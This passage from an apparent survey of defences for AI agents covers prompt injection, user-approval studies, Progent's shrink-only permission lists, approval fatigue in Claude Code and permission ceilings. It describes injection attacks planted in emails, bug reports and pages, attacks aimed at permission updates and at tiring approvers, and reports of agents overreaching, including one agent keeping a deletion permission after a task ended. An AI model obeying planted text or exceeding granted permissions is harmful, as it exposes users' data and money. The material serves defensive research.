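| o1, Reddit | 36.1 | 1.67 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| o3-mini, GitLab | 14.6 | 3.65 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| o3-mini, Reddit | 61.1 | 1.08 | 25.0 | 58.3 |
| o4-mini, GitLab | 25.0 | 3.06 | 64.6 | 72.9 |
| o4-mini, Reddit | 52.8 | 1.00 | 36.1 | 63.9 |

With Prudentia, no attack diverted the agent and no task needed an intervention, because the agent never had to open a variable. To upvote a post, it has to find the upvote button and click it, whatever the post contains. Its context therefore stays trusted, and every click complies with the policy. Kolluri and colleagues expect FIDES to do about as well on these tasks. The results are weak evidence about performance on browser tasks such as choosing the best-reviewed product, where the agent has to act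 on what strangers wrote.

The higher completion rates are more informative than the attack rates. The planted instructions often confused the ordinary agent, while Prudentia's main model never saw them. The comparison of attack rates is somewhat unfair. On AgentDojo, the researchers assumed that a person would stop any harmful call that came up for approval. On WASP, they counted each time an attack diverted the ordinary agent, with no user to stop it.

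### When users approve the wrong action

That assumption matters even more for restricted agents, because asking the user can undo a refusal that has just stopped an attack. Microsoft describes an agent that reads a public bug report containing planted instructions to post a file of secrets as a comment. The label check blocks the comment, but if the developer has turned on approvals, the program asks the user whether to post it anyway. A strict rule would have stopped the attack, whereas with approvals the attack succeeds if the user says yes.

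The program, not the model, decides when Prudentia must ask the user for approval, so an attacker can't suppress the request. The attacker may still influence what the user sees in the request. Kolluri and colleagues left the design of these requests for later work, but suggested showing the labels and the origin of the data.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts of this kind on 80 volunteers. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six harmful requests using one of four versions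 of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved (%) | Harmless requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

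Provenance recorded by label tracking can therefore make approvals safer, but even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. It is uncertain whether organising the facts works better than listing them, since the 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. In a separate study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people asked to approve each action individually accepted 40.3 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, though the agent in that study overreached without any attacker.

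These rates can be used to estimate roughly how much security an operator gives up by relying on user approval. In tests by Palumbo and colleagues, about 25 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-4o without a defence, and 1.5 percent did under strict rules. If each attack that succeeded without a defence had needed one approval, and users had approved 55 percent of them, about 14 percent of all attacks would have succeeded. With the best prompt, about 6 percent would have. Real users might do worse, because half the requests in the approval study were harmful, and people who rarely see an attack have less reason to look for one.

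Users also refuse legitimate requests, which lowers task completion. The intervention measures assume that they approve every call in a successful run. If a user approves each harmless action with a probability of 91.7 percent, independently of the others, the chance of getting through the whole ten-item to-do list is

0.917¹⁰ ≈ 0.42.

Someone who has approved nine items will usually approve the tenth, so the true figure is probably higher. This is still a practical argument for endorsement, which gives the user only one chance to refuse.

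Hossain and colleagues suggest having the program block clear violations and asking the user only when the program lacks the evidence to decide. When their monitor blocked both violations and unclear cases, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 of 120 attacked runs with a small open model, and completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100 of 120. However, the monitor checked each action against limits written for that task. A general rule against acting on untrusted text would block far more, including the meeting request, so an operator with such a rule has more reason to ask the user.

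Neither study asked people to endorse data. Finding a planted instruction in a long email seems harder than judging one proposed action, and a mistake lets more harmful actions through. Until someone tests how well people judge data, endorsement is easiest to justify when the agent's remaining tools can do only limited damage, such as creating calendar entries the user can delete.

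## Permissions that shrink automatically and grow only with consent

A user can approve one action or vouch for one piece of data, but an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs several tools nobody foresaw. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and allows only the calls on a list written for the current task. The agent can request all the tools it needs at once, as a change to this list. In the paper's 2026 version, the list can shrink at any time without approval, but it can grow only if an approver agrees. If the approver always refuses, the restriction is one-way, and each approved addition relaxes it.

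### A list written from the user's request

A language model writes the initial list of rules before the agent reads any outside data, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. Each rule names a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a fixed recipient. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error with the reason, so the agent can try something else. An organisation can add permanent rules that a task's list cannot override.

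The list therefore depends on what the user asked for, while a context label depends on what the agent has read. For the meeting request from the earlier sections, the list would presumably let the agent read mail and create an event, because the request mentions both. The agent could create the Friday event without approval. But the request doesn't specify the time or the guests, so the list couldn't limit them, and an attacker could choose both through a planted email. Shi and colleagues don't try to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, or attacks on the text of the agent's answer.

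After each tool call, the model decides whether the list may need to change without seeing the tool's result, so text planted in the result can't affect this decision. If a change may be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new list. An attacker can influence this proposal, so Progent compares it with the current list before applying it.

### The set-inclusion test

Let P be the current list, P′ the proposed one, and A(P) the set of all tool calls that P allows. The proposal is a narrowing if

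A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other proposal is an expansion, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one.

Progent can't compare the two sets call by call, because a tool that sends text accepts an unlimited number of different messages. Instead, it turns the rules for each tool t into a logical formula Φₜ. The formula is true for the arguments v if at least one rule allows the call and no rule forbids it. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether such formulas can be satisfied, then checks for every tool that

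Φ′ₜ(v) ⇒ Φₜ(v) for all v.

In effect, the solver looks for a call that the new list would allow and the old one would block. Suppose the old list allows payments of up to $100 to anyone. Allowing only payments of up to $50 to the landlord would narrow the permissions. Allowing only payments of up to $150 to the landlord would expand them, even though it excludes everyone else, because the old list would have blocked a $120 payment to the landlord.

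Between two approvals, the lists therefore satisfy

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …,

by the same induction as for the context label. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. A model that has fallen for an attack can propose a new permission but can't grant it. The attacker can still cause trouble through narrowings, since an email that persuades the model to drop a necessary tool would take effect at once. Restoring the tool would then count as an expansion and need approval.

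### The to-do email, call by call

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The request doesn't say what those actions are.

1. The initial list allows only a mail search for that sender and subject. The agent runs the search and finds an instruction to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account.
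2. The model proposes adding three tools, which read emails, look up the user's Slack details and send Slack messages. The solver classifies this as an expansion, and the approver accepts it.
3. The agent looks up the Slack details and learns that the user's handle is "alice". The model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that handle. This is a narrowing, so Progent applies it immediately.
4. The agent reads the 20 most recent emails. One contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model falls for it and proposes adding the tool for sending email, the solver reports another expansion and the approver can refuse.
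5. The agent, misled by the same email, tries to forward the inbox anyway. Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary to Slack and finishes the task.

Refusing every expansion would have stopped the agent after it found Alice's email, while accepting every expansion could have let it send the inbox to the attacker. The solver determines only that each request adds permissions, so the approver has to recognise that one comes from the email the user named and the other from a stranger's.

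The approval in step 2 also briefly allows Slack messages to anyone, because the agent doesn't have the user's handle yet. Progent could instead have requested approval for the look-up tool first and for messages to "alice" afterwards. That would have granted less access but required the user to answer two questions.

### What the headline results measure

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the model that writes the lists, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Shi and colleagues report little or no loss of task completion on either benchmark.

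In these runs, however, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver's result therefore had no effect on what the agent could do, so these runs don't measure a one-way restriction. They mostly show how rarely GPT-4o proposed the permission an attacker wanted.

The researchers also compared four ways of handling updates on AgentDojo.

| Setting | Can the list shrink? | Can it grow? | Attack success |
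|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | No | No | 2.5% |
| Deny every expansion | Yes | No | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve every expansion | Yes | Yes | 1.0% |
| Human review | Yes | If the reviewer agrees | 0% |

The fixed list stopped fewer attacks than the list that could grow, because a vague request produces broad rules, which the fixed list could not narrow later. Denying every expansion instead of approving them all prevented less than one additional successful attack per 100 attempts. Denying expansions would help more against an attacker who could reliably fool the model that proposes the updates.

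An earlier version of the paper reports exact completion percentages with a fixed list and with automatic updates. The percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks.

| Suite | Tasks | Finished, no defence | Finished, fixed list | Finished, automatic updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 28 | 28 | 27 |
| Travel | 20 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Banking | 16 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Slack | 21 | 20 | 13 | 19 |
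| Total | 97 | 77 | 68 | 74 |

A list that can only shrink never allows a call that the fixed initial list would block. These figures therefore suggest that if the approver denied every expansion, the agent would finish at most about 68 tasks, apart from random variation. On this estimate, a pure one-way rule loses at least 6 tasks compared with automatic approval and at least 9 compared with no defence. The loss could be smaller in the 2026 version, which reports that even the fixed list maintained task completion.

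The strict label rules prevent the agent from completing far more tasks, about 40 of the 97 in the experiment by Costa and colleagues. Progent prevents fewer because reading a stranger's text doesn't by itself remove a tool that the user's request called for, but the text can still influence how the agent uses that tool. With the fixed list, 9.7 percent of the banking attacks succeeded, compared with none under the label rules.

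### Automatic approval depends on the model

The earlier experiments also varied the model that writes and updates the list, but always used GPT-4o as the agent. The last two attack rates in the right-hand column come from adding up the results for the four suites.

| Model that writes the list | Finished, fixed list | Finished, automatic updates | Attack success, fixed list (%) | Attack success, automatic updates (%) |
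|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68 | 74 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 74 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| o3-mini | 62 | 62 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59 | 61 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60 | 63 | 2.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 59 | 63 | 2.5 | 13.8 |

Updates improved both task completion and security when GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them. When Llama wrote them, they recovered 3 tasks but made attacks about nine times as likely to succeed, because nobody could refuse the permissions that attackers tricked Llama into proposing. The solver in the 2026 version would flag such proposals as expansions, but this helps only if the approver refuses them.

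Shi and colleagues also wrote attacks aimed at the updates. Adding a line that told the model to permit the necessary tools raised the overall attack success rate from 2.2 to 4.0 percent, and in banking from 2.8 to 12.5 percent. They tested only three such attacks, all written by hand, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

The model calls also take time. The average AgentDojo task took 13.25 seconds, including 1.55 seconds to write the first list and 7.20 seconds for updates. Checking the agent's calls against the list took 0.002 seconds.

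### Tasks that reveal their needs late

In the 2026 experiments on AgentDojo, only 6 percent of updates were expansions that needed approval. This doesn't mean that 6 percent of tasks needed one, since a task can involve several updates. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, put the average AgentDojo task at about 3.5 steps. If each step led to at most one update, the user would have to answer about

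3.5 × 0.06 ≈ 0.2 requests per task,

or one every five tasks. That is a light burden, but the benchmark helps to make it so. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after seeing the data. Their count is much lower than the 20 or so data-dependent tasks that Costa and colleagues found, because it treats paying a bill stored in a text file as predictable. The agent knows in advance that it will read a file and send money, though not how much or to whom.

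AgentDyn, their own benchmark, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. In every task, the agent must replan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. On average, a task takes 7.1 steps and the agent has 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo.

| Agent | Completion, no defence (%) | Completion, Progent (%) | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, Progent (%) |
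|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 6.7 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 0.0 |

With GPT-4o, the number of completed tasks fell from 32 to 4. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to inaccurate permission lists. With more tools to choose from, the model made more mistakes, and over a long task these built up until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. The researchers told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so refusals by a cautious user can't explain the result. A person reviewing the updates could have restored a missing tool only if the model had proposed it.

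Systems with hand-written rules block the same kinds of task. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a fixed policy that limits an agent to the recipients and purposes in the user's request or the company directory. The researchers checked each AgentDojo task's correct sequence of calls against this policy, without running a model, and found that it allowed 91 of the 97 tasks. Five of the six blocked tasks were in Slack, where the agent had to invite someone whose email address appeared only on a web page. The policy also blocked 89 percent of the attackers' goals that required a consequential action. In travel, most of the goals it failed to block involved calendar events or hotel reviews, which have no outside recipient.

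*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of approved payees on a small part of the banking suite with two current models. Both models completed all the tasks without a defence and 80 percent with the list, because the list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. No attack succeeded without the list, so on this test the list only reduced task completion. Asking the user about the new payee could have let the payment through, but a user who is asked might also approve a payment to a thief.

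### How carefully people answer permission prompts

Coding agents provide the best evidence about how people use that power, because their users answer many such questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced an automatic alternative to these prompts, says that Claude Code's default settings asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent.

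Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

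These testers did much worse than the volunteers Hossain and colleagues had asked to judge requests. Those volunteers approved at most 55 percent of the harmful ones. Anthropic's test is closer to ordinary use, in which prompts interrupt other work and the requests are almost always safe. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose. Fatigue also may not be the only reason for the fall from 17 to 5 percent, because people who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click through them fastest.

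Users also avoid prompts by granting broad permissions in advance. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. A system like Progent would classify each of these changes as an expansion, but its solver compares only the text of permitted calls, so it couldn't detect that permission to run any Python program includes permission to delete files.

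A sandbox instead reduces prompts by isolating the agent's tools so that they can't do serious damage. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation. The comparison doesn't include a figure for how many prompts a sandbox prevents.

### A classifier in place of the user

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic let a model approve the actions. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each potentially harmful call based on the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the tools' results. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89 percent. The testers refused only 6 of the dangerous commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked only 943.

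This is strong evidence against relying on tired users, although the company that reported it sells the product and used the results to justify changing the default. The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. In an earlier test reported by Anthropic, it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary calls.

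In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. It also sometimes took approval of one action as approval of a similar one. A person deciding whether to expand an agent's permissions faces the reverse problem of foreseeing everything the new permission will cover.

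If the classifier blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, the program starts asking the user for approval again. This prevents the agent from getting stuck, but it leaves the most suspicious sessions to human review, which caught fewer dangerous commands than the classifier in the test. Repeated blocks may make the user more alert, but Anthropic's study didn't test this.

### Rarer questions and wider grants

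Progent prompts users less often than a coding agent that requires approval for every command, which should help them pay attention. But each answer covers more actions. If a user approves the tool for sending email without limiting the recipient, an attacker can use it until the task ends or a later update narrows the rule.

Anthropic's test gives a rough idea of how these effects compare. Suppose an attacker wants three harmful actions. A tired user who approves each dangerous request with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, lets all three through with a probability of

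0.95³ ≈ 0.86.

A fresh user who receives one broad request has an 83 percent chance of approving it, and all three actions then go through. The two results are almost the same. Separate requests did far better than a broad one in the previous section's calculation, but the user there missed only 10 percent of hostile requests. Separate requests therefore protect an attentive user far better than a broad one does, but they hardly protect a user who approves nearly everything.

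Asking users less often achieves little by itself, since even the fresh testers missed 83 percent of the dangerous commands. What users are asked may matter more. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its requests to run a command. This suggests that people read plans more closely, though many probably reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they have spotted a danger.

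Despite these weaknesses, asking the user reduced successful attacks in a model of user fatigue from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). The model assumes that each prompt in a session of ten tasks makes the user more likely to approve the next one. Under its central assumptions, an attack succeeded in 62 percent of sessions if the agent never asked and in 35 percent if it asked about everything, though these figures depend on how fast users are assumed to tire. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, the agent needed an average of 0.75 approvals per task and completed all 97 tasks with simulated approvers. Letting an approval cover similar later actions made no difference because no AgentDojo task repeats a similar action, so the benchmark can't measure how many questions broader approvals would save.

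An attacker can also deliberately tire the user by making the agent ask for approval repeatedly. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, this attack always succeeded against one type of simulated approver when the program set no limit on requests, and succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time when the program set one. An operator using Progent could limit how often the model may propose an expansion the user has already refused.

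Asking users to write rules in advance reduces prompts further, but it also seems to reduce protection. In Yan's study, participants either approved actions one by one or first wrote four rules for a simulated day of 18 actions. In the initial randomised sample, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than individual approvals did (95 percent interval, 10 to 40 points). Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules.

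The results also don't support the hope that people answer prompts more carefully when an agent asks them less often. Participants with rules approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions that still reached a prompt, compared with 40.3 percent for participants who reviewed every action individually. The rules determined which actions reached a prompt, so the difference may reflect harder cases rather than less attention.

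### A ceiling and an end date

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose setting an upper limit when the user first grants permissions. If B is this ceiling and the system later proposes the permissions P*, the agent receives only

P* ∩ B.

The system can always remove permissions. It can also add permissions below the ceiling set by the user's earlier grant, without asking again, if certain evidence, such as a passed test, supports the change. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

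For the to-do email, the user could set a ceiling that includes reading mail and posting to their own Slack account. The agent would receive the three tools without asking, and nobody could be tricked into adding outside email halfway through the task. But the user would have to predict what Alice's list might require. If the ceiling is too low, the agent stops or asks again, while a ceiling high enough for any list Alice might write also allows much of what an attacker might want. Zhang and Zhang warn that when an agent can produce the required evidence itself, the ceiling is the only security guarantee.

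They also suspend the grant if the agent or its task changes in a way the user didn't agree to in advance. For example, a user who lets a coding agent edit and test a program may not have meant to let it publish the program later. Progent's lists apply to a single task, but permissions that last longer need such limits.

Existing products don't always end a permission when users expect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, asked for permission to delete files in a folder. Contrary to the on-screen warning, starting a new task didn't end this permission, and the old task still had it when the user restarted it later. In another test, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the user had chosen to approve every such action. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. Careful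 answers don't protect users if the program doesn't ask, or if it keeps a permission they believe has ended.
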